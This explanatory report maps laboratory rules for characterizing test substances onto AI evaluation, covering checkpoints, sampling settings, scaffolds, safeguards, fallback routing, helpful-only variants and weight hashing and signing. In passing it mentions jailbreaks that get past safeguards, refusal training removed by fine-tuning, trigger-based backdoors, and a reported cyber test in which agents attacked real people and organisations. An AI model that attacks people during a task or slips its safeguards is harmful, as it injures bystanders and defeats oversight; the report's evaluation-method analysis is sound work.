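# Test item characterization: establishing which AI model was evaluated

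## What laboratories must know about a substance they test, and what that means for an AI model

Test item characterization means establishing exactly what is being tested and keeping the evidence. The law requires it of laboratories that study the safety of drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals, since a finding that a substance left rats unharmed is of little use if nobody can show which substance the rats ate. People who evaluate AI models have the same need, because a model's name often doesn't identify exactly what was tested. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize runs as a benchmark. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with different software around it. Both scores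 are sound, but a reader who sees either one labeled only "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" can't tell which setup produced it.

### Good Laboratory Practice and the test item

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a quality system for non-clinical safety studies, the tests in animals, cells or fields that companies submit to regulators when they want to sell a product. It governs how laboratories plan, conduct, report and archive these studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, recommended its GLP Principles to member countries in 1981. The same decision obliges members to accept each other's safety data when laboratories have followed the Principles and the OECD's test guidelines. A regulator may therefore have to rely on a study from a laboratory on another continent, so the report must contain enough detail for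 someone outside that laboratory to establish what was tested.

The United States has its own rules, which are similar to the OECD's. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations to drugs, food additives and medical devices, among other things. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies Part 792 of Title 40 to industrial chemicals. Every study has a sponsor, usually the company that makes and supplies the substance, and a study director, the scientist responsible for the whole study.

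The OECD's *Management, Characterisation and Use of Test Items* (2018), number 19 in its GLP series, gives the fullest guidance on the substance itself. It defines a test item as an article that is the subject of a study. AI evaluators sometimes use the term differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of ten governments and their AI institutes), uses it for a single question put to the model. In the laboratory sense, the model is the test item, and the questions are better called tasks.

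### What the laboratory has to document

Under section 58.105 of the FDA's rules, someone must determine and document the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch, "or other characteristics which will appropriately define" the article. The last phrase allows for substances that a purity figure does not suit. A batch comes from one cycle of manufacture, so a chemist can expect it to be uniform. Two drums with the same chemical name may come from different cycles and contain different by-products, so a laboratory that switches batches partway through a study must characterize both.

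The rules differ on when this documentation is due. The EPA's text, in *Test, Control, and Reference Substances* on the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires it before the substance enters a study. The FDA's text does not include this requirement. The OECD lets the fuller characterization run alongside the study as long as it is complete by the end, but expects laboratories to have enough information to confirm the identity of a dose before giving it to an animal. Both American agencies also want the manufacturing method documented, and the EPA requires a record of where that documentation is kept. A laboratory can therefore test a substance without having seen how it was made, provided the sponsor has documented the method and the study states where the documentation is kept.

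Substances can change over time, so the laboratory needs to know how stable the test item is in storage and under the test conditions. The American rules let the laboratory either determine this before the study starts or analyse each batch periodically during the study. An expiry date is the last day on which anyone should use the material, while a retest date is the day on which someone should check whether it is still fit for use. Laboratories usually cannot set either date in advance for radioactively labelled substances, so the OECD has them measure radiopurity at the start of the study instead.

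Most of this information comes from the sponsor, often as a certificate of analysis, the supplier's document on a batch's identity, purity and other properties. The OECD also accepts a laboratory report, a letter or an email, but it expects the laboratory to make its own checks before dosing. On arrival, staff compare the label on the container with the certificate, check that colour and consistency match the description, and run their own analysis where warranted. They record how much they received, how much they used and how much remains, and they investigate any discrepancy. The final report names who characterized the substance and who was responsible for it.

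Laboratories seldom give animals an undiluted chemical. They mix it into water, oil or feed, which is called the vehicle. The chemical may settle at the bottom of the bottle or break down in the oil, so the laboratory has to determine the concentration of the test item in the vehicle and whether the mixture is uniform and stays stable. The EPA's rules also require the laboratory to provide assurance that the vehicle does not interfere with the integrity of the test.

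Laboratories also keep a reserve sample of each batch so that someone can analyse it again if the results are questioned. The American rules require one for studies of more than four weeks, and the OECD requires one for all but short-term studies. Staff take the sample when the batch arrives or when they first open the container, so that it represents what the study used, and the archive keeps it for as long as its quality permits evaluation. In its answers to frequently asked questions about GLP, the OECD extends this requirement to products that a sponsor delivers already mixed and ready to use.

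Missing or inadequate characterization is a deviation from the Principles, but it does not void a study. The study director must describe in the final report's compliance statement how the deviation affects the validity of the data. If the information is difficult or impossible to collect, the laboratory must justify its absence. The FDA makes one exception, accepting a marketed product's labelling as sufficient characterization when a laboratory uses the product as a control, the article against which it compares the test item. This is presumably because the maker of a marketed drug already answers to a regulator for its contents.

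### What there is to document in an AI model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its architecture and weights define the calculation. The architecture is the calculation's layout, and the weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the output is good. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. A released model is normally a checkpoint that the developer has trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

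Outside evaluators often have no access to a model's weights. They send text to an endpoint, a network address through which a provider runs the model, and get text back. The provider runs the weights on a serving stack, which comprises the hardware, the inference software and the number format. Some providers quantize the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and money, which can change the answers. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities".

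The model may also receive a system prompt before the evaluator's question. This is a set of standing instructions, such as "answer briefly" or "you are a customer service assistant". Either the provider or the evaluator can write it, and any change to it can change the answers.

Next come the sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each token. For every candidate the model computes a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the help of a number T, the temperature. It divides each score by T, raises e (about 2.718) to the result, and divides by the total over all candidates:

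p(i) = e^(s(i)/T) / Σ e^(s(j)/T)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the model can choose from only three tokens: Canberra with a score of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Canberra's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. An evaluator who asked the question a hundred times would therefore mark roughly 67, 87 or 51 answers correct, even though the model's weights were the same. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, though the International Network notes that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider groups requests. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, Canberra and Sydney together exceed 90%, so Melbourne is removed and Canberra's probability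 rises to 73%.

Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much intermediate working they produce before answering. Higher settings generally cost more and give better results, and the size of the improvement depends on the subject.

A model by itself only produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, also known as a harness. This is software that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and manages how much of the earlier exchange it receives at each step. How the scaffold manages that exchange can greatly affect the model's score. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score with two different settings.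 One retained the model's previous reasoning from step to step. The other was compaction, which condenses a long history so that it still fits into the text the model can take in at once. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from runs with different harnesses, but the runs also differed in reasoning effort, as the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The headline over Constantin's article attributes the whole gap to the harness, but the two scores alone can't show how much each change contributed. A laboratory would have the same problem if it changed both the dose and the vehicle between two tests.

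Finally, there are safeguards: training that makes a model refuse requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that look for misuse. A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, so safeguards can lower a capability score. A low score on questions about dangerous chemistry may mean that the model can't answer them or that its safeguards prevented it from answering. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

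The AI counterpart of a test item is a model in a fully stated configuration, including its serving provider and safeguards, because the weights alone would not be enough to identify what was tested.

### The counterparts, and where they slip

| What the laboratory documents | Counterpart for an AI model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Name or registry number | Snapshot name, a dated or versioned name for one fixed release | The provider assigns the name and can withdraw it |
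| Batch | Checkpoint | Exact copies of a checkpoint are identical, where a batch is only uniform |
| Composition | Weights and architecture | A complete list that hardly helps anyone predict behaviour |
| Purity | Absence of undeclared changes, such as quantization or a hidden system prompt | No percentage expresses it, and a small change can have a large effect |
| Strength, or biological activity | Results on tasks for which published scores exist | The results move with the settings and the scaffold |
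| Certificate of analysis | Developer's statement of which model it supplied, and in what configuration | It has no customary form |
| Verification on arrival | Checks that the endpoint serves the model it names | The evaluator usually sees only outputs |
| Vehicle | Scaffold | A vehicle should do nothing, while a scaffold should help |
| Stability under test conditions | No change to the served model during the study | Weights do not decay; people replace them |
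| Expiry date | Retirement date, when the provider stops serving the model | The model is as good as ever the day after, but out of reach |
| Reserve sample | Preserved copy of the weights | Often only the developer can keep one |

The vehicle row is the most likely to mislead. A toxicologist chooses corn oil because it should have no effect of its own, and can check this by dosing a second group of animals with the oil alone. A scaffold is meant to raise performance, and it has no equivalent of the oil-only group because it can't solve tasks without a model. An evaluator therefore can't subtract the scaffold's contribution and has to treat the scaffold as part of what the score measures.

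Two other passages in the OECD's guidance fit this situation better. When a sponsor delivers a substance already mixed, the final report should state who prepared the mixture and where, and should still characterize the active ingredient. Testing a finished AI product, with the provider's own system prompt and tools built in, is similar. The guidance also says that a laboratory testing only a component of a medical device should have information on the full device when possible. Likewise, an evaluator who runs a bare model through an endpoint is testing a component if the public will use that model inside an application with browsing and memory.

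The practice of verifying a substance on arrival carries over fairly well to AI models, at least as a first check. The International Network advises evaluators to run a small exploratory set of tasks, compare the results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigate if they are not broadly consistent. This is like checking the colour of a powder. It would catch a badly misconfigured model but would probably miss a slightly different one.

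The concession for marketed controls applies least well to AI models. A toxicologist may identify a marketed drug by its product name, but a product name does not reliably identify an AI model. A provider can change the model it serves under the same name, and nothing comparable to drug regulation ties the name to a specific model. Evaluations often compare a new model with established ones, so the established models need the same characterization as the model under test. Otherwise, a difference in scores cannot be attributed to specific models.

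The rule on deviations, by contrast, applies to AI models almost unchanged. An outside evaluator will nearly always lack some information about the model, such as its number format or the text of a hidden prompt. GLP requires the study director to name such a gap in the report and assess its effect on the result, but not to abandon the study. This gives readers more information than a model name and a percentage alone.

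### Substances that composition cannot define

The largest mismatch is in the composition row. A simple chemical's composition is nearly all a laboratory needs to know about it. Under REACH and CLP, the European Union's regulations on registering and classifying chemicals, a substance that is at least 80% one constituent is named after that constituent, and the rest counts as impurity (European Chemicals Agency, *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP*, 2023). A liquid that is 91% m-xylene and 5% o-xylene is named m-xylene. Once chemists know the molecule, they can look up its boiling point and often a good deal about its toxicity.

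A model's weights can't be characterized the way a chemical substance can. They have no main constituent and impurities to measure, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the model will pass a chemistry exam or refuse to write a phishing email. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting the internal workings of models, but finding out what a model does still mostly requires running it.

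Regulators have long faced a version of this problem with substances such as lavender oil and petroleum. The OECD's guidance covers substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products and biological materials (UVCBs). Some have too many constituents to list, while others have a composition that is largely unknown or varies in ways that are hard to predict. Under the guidance, the manufacturing process, the origin or both can define the composition instead. The phrase "other characteristics" in the American rules leaves room for the same approach.

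ECHA identifies a UVCB substance by its name, its source and the process that made it. It does not regard the word "impurities" as relevant to these substances, because there is no sharp line between their constituents and impurities. Any significant change of source or process is likely to produce a different substance, which the manufacturer must register again. A well-defined mixture, by contrast, can come from a new source by a new process and remain the same substance, as long as its composition stays within the specified range. An extract from a different plant species counts as a different substance even if the chemistry looks similar, and so does a chemical derivative of an extract.

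This suits AI models much better than purity does. A model's source is its developer, its training data and any earlier model it started from. Its process is the training, including the developer's final steps to shape its behaviour. By ECHA's logic, further training makes a model a new test item, even if its weights barely change, just as acetylated lavender extract is no longer plain lavender extract.

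The guidance on particular kinds of complex substances also suggests parallels for AI models. Chemists may add a fingerprint, such as the pattern of peaks in a chromatogram, which identifies a substance even when they can't name everything in it. A model's answers to a fixed set of prompts could serve as a similar fingerprint. Refiners make petroleum products to performance specifications rather than compositional ones, so the contents vary with the crude oil while the fuel's performance stays within specification. Some AI products similarly keep the same brand name while the model changes. The main identifier for an enzyme is the reaction it catalyses, and a single classification number can cover proteins of different sequence and origin because they have the same function. Evaluators should be careful about applying this approach to models, because two models with equal scores on a benchmark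 share a function in that sense but may still differ on everything the benchmark left out.

Defining a model by origin and process has two difficulties. The first is that the developer knows both but may publish little about either. A tolerable arrangement, based on the EPA's clause on methods of synthesis, would be for the developer to document the training and the evaluator to record who holds the documentation. Reporting standards for AI evaluations similarly ask evaluators to state what they could not see. The second, more basic difficulty is that repeating the process does not reproduce the same model. If a distillery repeats its process, regulators treat the result as another batch of the same substance. If a developer repeats a training run from a different random starting point, the result is a different set of weights, whose behaviour may be similar overall but different on any particular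 task. Origin and process can therefore establish what kind of model an evaluator has, but identifying the individual model still requires the checkpoint. This is easier for an AI model than for lavender oil, because anyone who holds the file of weights can compare it with another, number by number, and find out whether the two are the same.

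## Choosing which version of the model to test

One round of training leaves a developer with many versions of a model: checkpoints saved along the way, variants trained for special purposes, and the release model, which can run with or without filters around it. An evaluator should choose which to test based on the claim the result has to support. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a stranger with an ordinary account can't get a model that knows a lot of chemistry to help make a weapon, that a thief who copied the weights couldn't either, and that students who ask it about their homework mostly get correct answers. Testing a single version can't settle all three claims, because the stranger, the thief and the student would each be using something different.

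A stranger reaches the model through the developer's filters and can try to word requests to get past them. A thief who steals the weights avoids those filters, because they run on the developer's servers, and can also train the model further until it stops refusing. A student uses a finished product, with a system prompt, tools and sometimes several models under one name.

For the two claims about harm, a low score is reassuring only if the tested version was at least as able and willing to help as the one the attacker would have, and a high score is worrying only if it was no more able and willing. A model that fails a set of weapons questions with every safeguard off would almost certainly fail them with the safeguards on too, because a filter adds no knowledge. But failing them with the safeguards on doesn't show that the model would fail them for a thief, who could remove the safeguards.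 For claims about ordinary use, readers want the score that users would actually get, so an upper or lower limit is not much help.

### Pretrained weights and helpful-only variants

Pretrained weights are the model's weights after it has learned to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, but before post-training, when the developer turns it into an assistant.

A pretrained model tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so a low score may only mean that the evaluator asked in the wrong format. A high score is more informative, because it shows that the model had the knowledge before any safety training and that anyone holding the weights could extract it. Pretrained weights are therefore the right version to test when a developer claims to have kept dangerous material out of the training data, provided the evaluator first trains the model enough to answer questions.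 They are unsuitable for assessing ordinary use or misuse through the developer's service, because customers there normally get the post-trained model.

A helpful-only variant is a model that the developer has trained to comply with all requests, or has left without the training that teaches refusal. A low score on one is about the best evidence prompting alone can give that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic reported how well the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which by itself would have shown only that it declines when asked directly. The helpful-only version tried but remained well below the capability needed to run such an operation on its own, so a propagandist who stole the weights would not have gained much.

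A high score on a helpful-only variant means that someone who stole the model could get that level of help. Keeping that help from an outsider with an ordinary account depends on the safeguards, which then need their own test. The score has little bearing on ordinary use, since ordinary users never use this variant.

Helpful-only variants are separate test items because their training differs from the release model's. They may also come from an earlier point in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company's helpful-only model still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses experts noticed, such as overconfident plans and a shortage of new ideas, were somewhat more pronounced in that variant than in the release model.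 A low score from a helpful-only model is therefore good evidence of the most a model can do, but not proof. A thief with time and money could fine-tune the weights on the task being tested, so the strictest test of the theft claim includes that fine-tuning.

### The release model with safeguards off and on

When evaluators write "safeguards off", they usually mean that they switched off the filters around the model. They can't switch off refusal training, because it is in the weights. The two are easy to confuse, even within one document. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable is for the general public and has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic's card describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. Yet Anthropic used a helpful-only model for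 several of the biology scores because refusals had been lowering the results. Mythos 5.1 most likely runs without certain filters but keeps its refusal training. An evaluator should record both which filters were off and whether the weights included refusal training.

If a model scores low with its filters off, the result also applies to an outsider using the filtered version, provided that few of the failures were refusals. It applies less well to someone who steals the weights, because a thief can train the refusals away. A high score shows what vetted customers already have and the least that a thief would have. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding applies to stolen weights and privileged access, and doesn't establish what a member of the public could get from the filtered version. In a widely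 reported incident the following month, agents attacked real people and organisations during a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI ran the test with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, so its *Incident Report* describes agents in a configuration that the public can't get.

With the safeguards on, a low score under plain questioning shows that a casual user would fail. A determined user will rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. A test of outsider misuse therefore has to include testers who try these methods. Anthropic's testers judged that jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and a claim about outsider misuse needs this kind of finding. A high score on dangerous tasks with the safeguards on is the most serious result,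 because outsiders, vetted customers and anyone who stole the model could all get at least that much help.

A test of how a model performs in ordinary use should include its safeguards and their mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers, the programs used to decide what to block, also stop some benign requests. A security engineer who reads a score from the unfiltered model may expect help that the public version won't give.

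### Products that answer with more than one model

A finished product adds more layers to the model, such as a system prompt. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, claude.ai, than through the bare programming interface (API), because the site's system prompt includes safety instructions.

Some products also choose between models for each request, to save money, to match the difficulty of the question or to contain risk. Fable 5.1 does it for safety. On most interfaces, when its classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If a fraction f of the tasks goes to the fallback model, the product's score is

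S = (1 − f) × A + f × B

where A is the main model's score on the tasks it answers and B is the fallback's score on the rest. Suppose that the main model would score 80 on any kind of task and the fallback 60. If 5% of tasks go to the fallback, the product scores 79. If all of them do, it scores 60. And if the evaluator uses an interface where a flagged request simply gets a refusal, B is zero and the scores become 76 and 0.

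Those fractions are close to the real ones. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early statement by Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5, the preceding version, involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively like Mythos 5 in those sessions. On cybersecurity tests, though, the classifiers for Fable 5.1 fired consistently. Anthropic concluded that its performance there was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, so it published no separate cyber results for Fable. A reader could accurately describe Fable as about as good as either the top model or the older one, depending on the tasks.

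*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers dealt with this problem in June 2026, when Opus 4.8, an older model, handled some requests meant for Fable 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Most testers used the API, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could either count the refusal as a failure or turn on a setting that retried the request with Opus 4.8. Some wanted a "pure" score that excluded the older model's influence, and others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. Both are reasonable, since the pure score better reflects the model's own weights and the practical score better reflects what a customer gets, but a result is hard to interpret if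 the report doesn't state which score it used.

A score for a routed product is almost useless for judging the risk from model theft, since a thief would take the strongest model and ignore the routing. A low score applies to misuse by outsiders only while the routing works, because someone who words a request so that the classifier doesn't fire gets the stronger model. The routing can also change while the product's name stays the same. For example, Anthropic noted in a later edition of the Fable 5 card that it had changed one safeguard, on requests about developing frontier language models, so that it now triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Where the provider reveals which model answered, the evaluator should log it for every task. Where it doesn't, the test item is the product on the dates of the test, and the score can't be credited to any one model inside it.

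### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The best-known case of a score attached to the wrong version comes from a test of ordinary use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one, soon ranked Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maverick's rating was 1417 (a higher rating means that a model wins more of its comparisons), and Meta put the number in its press release.

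People had voted on a different model from the one Meta released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* recounts how researchers found in Meta's fine print that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", which TechCrunch reported first. LMArena responded within days, in a statement that the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. It wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to tighten its policy and added the downloadable version to the site.

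The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that in the published comparisons, the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. By April 12 the released version was ranked separately, in 32nd place. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the drop in quality because, as The Decoder noted, many models on the list were only marginally apart. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed uneven results elsewhere to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. This might account for some of the gap, but not for the customization, which LMArena and Meta both acknowledged.

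Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Al-Dahle's launch post, which Willison also reproduced, credited the 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The site had no explicit rule against custom models, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta did not say the results came from a different model than the freely available one. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me", because he couldn't use the model that had earned it. That seems right for someone choosing a model to build on, even though the score was a sound measurement of the unreleased version.

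Meta had also tested many candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on LMArena in the month before the release. They argued that a company gains an unfair advantage by testing many variants and publishing only the best score, and that nothing guaranteed that a listed model matched the one the public could use. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. Part of the advantage is luck, since one of fifty equally good models will score highest by chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. It adds that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. The reply is persuasive that new votes remove the effect of luck, but this works only if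 the votes are on the model the company released, and in Maverick's case they weren't.

The site, now called Arena, has since closed most of that gap. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a model listed shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Developers may still test several anonymous variants and choose the system prompt that Arena uses, which customers won't necessarily have.

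### Which versions developers say they tested

Often only the developer could have tested every version of a model for dangerous capabilities, so its own account matters most. Anthropic's September 2026 card is unusually detailed about the choice of version, which differs from one danger to the next.

| Test | Version that Anthropic used |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry experts probing for weapons help | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
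| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on designing new biological sequences | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5.1 through the API, safeguards off |
| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only variant |
| Cyber capability of the public version, Fable 5.1 | No published score; Anthropic equates it with Opus 4.8 |

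Most of these choices fit the claims. Anthropic wanted to know what the underlying model could contribute to a weapon, so it removed what would have hidden that ability. The influence result shows why the variant has to appear next to the score. The helpful-only model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk, and the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. A reader who thought that score described Fable 5.1 would badly misjudge what the public can do with it.

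The card is also inconsistent about which snapshot Anthropic tested. According to its summary of the catastrophic-risk tests, Anthropic ran all of them on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but the biology pages describe tests on the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic considers that snapshot representative but concedes that using it modestly reduces confidence in the conclusions. The mistake is probably harmless here, but anyone who read only the summary would record the wrong test item for the biology tests.

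Other developers have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight companies in late 2025. According to its entries on biological and chemical testing, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai ran their final safety tests on the version they released. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba include no such statement, and only Anthropic's mentions helpful-only variants. Testing the released version is a good way to assess ordinary use and misuse through the developer's service, but it is a poor choice for companies such as Z.ai that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away, as a thief could.

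### What outside evaluators can get

External evaluators can test only what the developer gives them access to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort that access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each token, and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers everything, including the signals that pass through the network. Helpful-only variants, earlier checkpoints and the option to turn filters on or off all count as black-box access in this scheme, so a developer can let outsiders test the right version without showing them its internals.

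Each kind of access that evaluators lack limits what they can claim. If they can use only the public model after release, they may be measuring its guardrails, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few runs for a reliable score. Without a helpful-only variant or a way to turn off the filters, they can't reliably tell whether a model is refusing to answer or unable to, so they can conclude little about what a thief could do with stolen weights. Without fine-tuning, they can't imitate a thief who would retrain the weights. Prompting alone is also an unreliable way to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information, so evaluators may have done so under private arrangements.

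Access also varies between evaluators. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. The independent testers of Fable 5 could not switch off its filters, and they had no access to Mythos 5. Two organizations can therefore publish different but correct scores for what looks like the same model.

Evaluators also have limited time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access and defines this as at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues read it as also requiring helpful-only variants and visible reasoning, though they acknowledge that the text is open to interpretation. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously,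 had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, through an API with visible reasoning. It ran a few of its own tests and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR disclosed this, so readers can see that its conclusion about the model's research ability depends partly on the developer's own measurements. With a longer window, the developer may still be changing the model, so the version tested can differ from the one it releases.

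An evaluator who can't get the version that a claim requires should narrow the claim to fit the version they have. For example, ordinary access is enough to support the modest finding that the public version did not help with these tasks when asked directly.

### From claim to test item

| Claim | Version to test | Result that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can't get dangerous help through the service | The product with safeguards on, under determined attack; a low score from a helpful-only variant also suffices | A low score with safeguards on and plain questions |
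| A thief, or anyone who downloads published weights, can't get it | A helpful-only variant, fine-tuned on the task if possible | Any low score with filters on |
| Vetted customers with relaxed filters can't get it | The release weights with the same filters relaxed | A low score from the public version |
| The developer kept the knowledge out of training | Pretrained weights, trained just enough to answer questions | Refusals by the release model |
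| Users will see this level of performance | The product or endpoint they will use, with its safeguards, system prompt and routing | A high score from a customized or unfiltered variant |
| One model is more capable than another | The same kind of version of both | A helpful-only score set against a filtered one |

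## Naming the weights: file hashes, snapshot names and the developer's statement

The evaluator has to name the tested version precisely enough that others can distinguish it from every other version. Anyone who has downloaded a model's files can compute a hash from them, which stays the same whatever the files are called. An evaluator who can only send text to an endpoint has to use the provider's name for the model, so the identification depends on the provider's promise about what that name refers to.

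### Hashes, manifests and commits

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from a file to identify it. The usual choice, SHA-256, starts from a fixed 256-bit number and mixes in the file one 64-byte block at a time, using 64 rounds of shifting and adding bits for each block. The final number is the hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Every block affects all the later steps, so even a tiny edit gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so in practice two different files won't share one by accident.

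A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which a developer would typically publish as dozens of files, along with smaller files that the software needs to run the model. The evaluator can hash each file, list the hashes and file names in a manifest, and then hash the manifest to get 64 characters that identify the whole set. Hashing 800 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If two people's results differ, they can compare their manifests line by line to find the file responsible, provided that both built the list in the same way.

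Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face provide an identifier for each version of a model. They keep the model in a repository managed by Git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. Every change creates a commit, and Git computes its 40-character identifier from the contents of the files, the author, the date and the previous commit. For very large files, the repository holds a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the identifier also depends on the weights. Like an alias, the name "main" refers to whichever commit is newest. If a report gives only a model's Hugging Face page, the files on that page may therefore have changed since the evaluation.

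The evaluator should record the commit identifier and also hash the files that the software loaded. Git normally computes commit identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. A commit identifier also describes the files on the site, which may differ from what the evaluator ran after converting or editing a download.

### Signed models

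A hash identifies a file but not its maker. Someone who replaces the weights on a download page could also replace the hash printed beside them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), an announcement for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, notes that sites such as Hugging Face give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. According to *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how people distribute open models.

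A developer can digitally sign a model by using a private key to compute a signature from a manifest of its files. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one manifest lists a hash for every file and one signature covers the whole manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't need to repackage the model.

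The person checking still has to know whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, ties each signature to an identity that the signer proves by logging in, for example with a company account. It also records each signing in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. To check a model, the evaluator supplies the files, the signature, the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it. Without the expected identity, the check could pass a doctored model that an impostor had signed under their own name. A successful check confirms that the files are the ones the signer signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it as confirming that the model is exactly what its creators intended, which is a little too strong. If a developer signs only when uploading, someone inside the company could have swapped the files beforehand.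 Maruseac and colleagues therefore recommend signing during training and checking again at every later use.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog is adopting it. If a developer hasn't signed a model, evaluators can still build the manifest with the OpenSSF software, which has an option to hash without signing, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*.

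### What the manifest has to cover

The hash of a weight file can change with almost no change in the model's behaviour, which can also change while the hash stays the same. Both cases appear in the earlier example, where a model at a temperature of 1 completed "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra about 67% of the time and Sydney about 24%.

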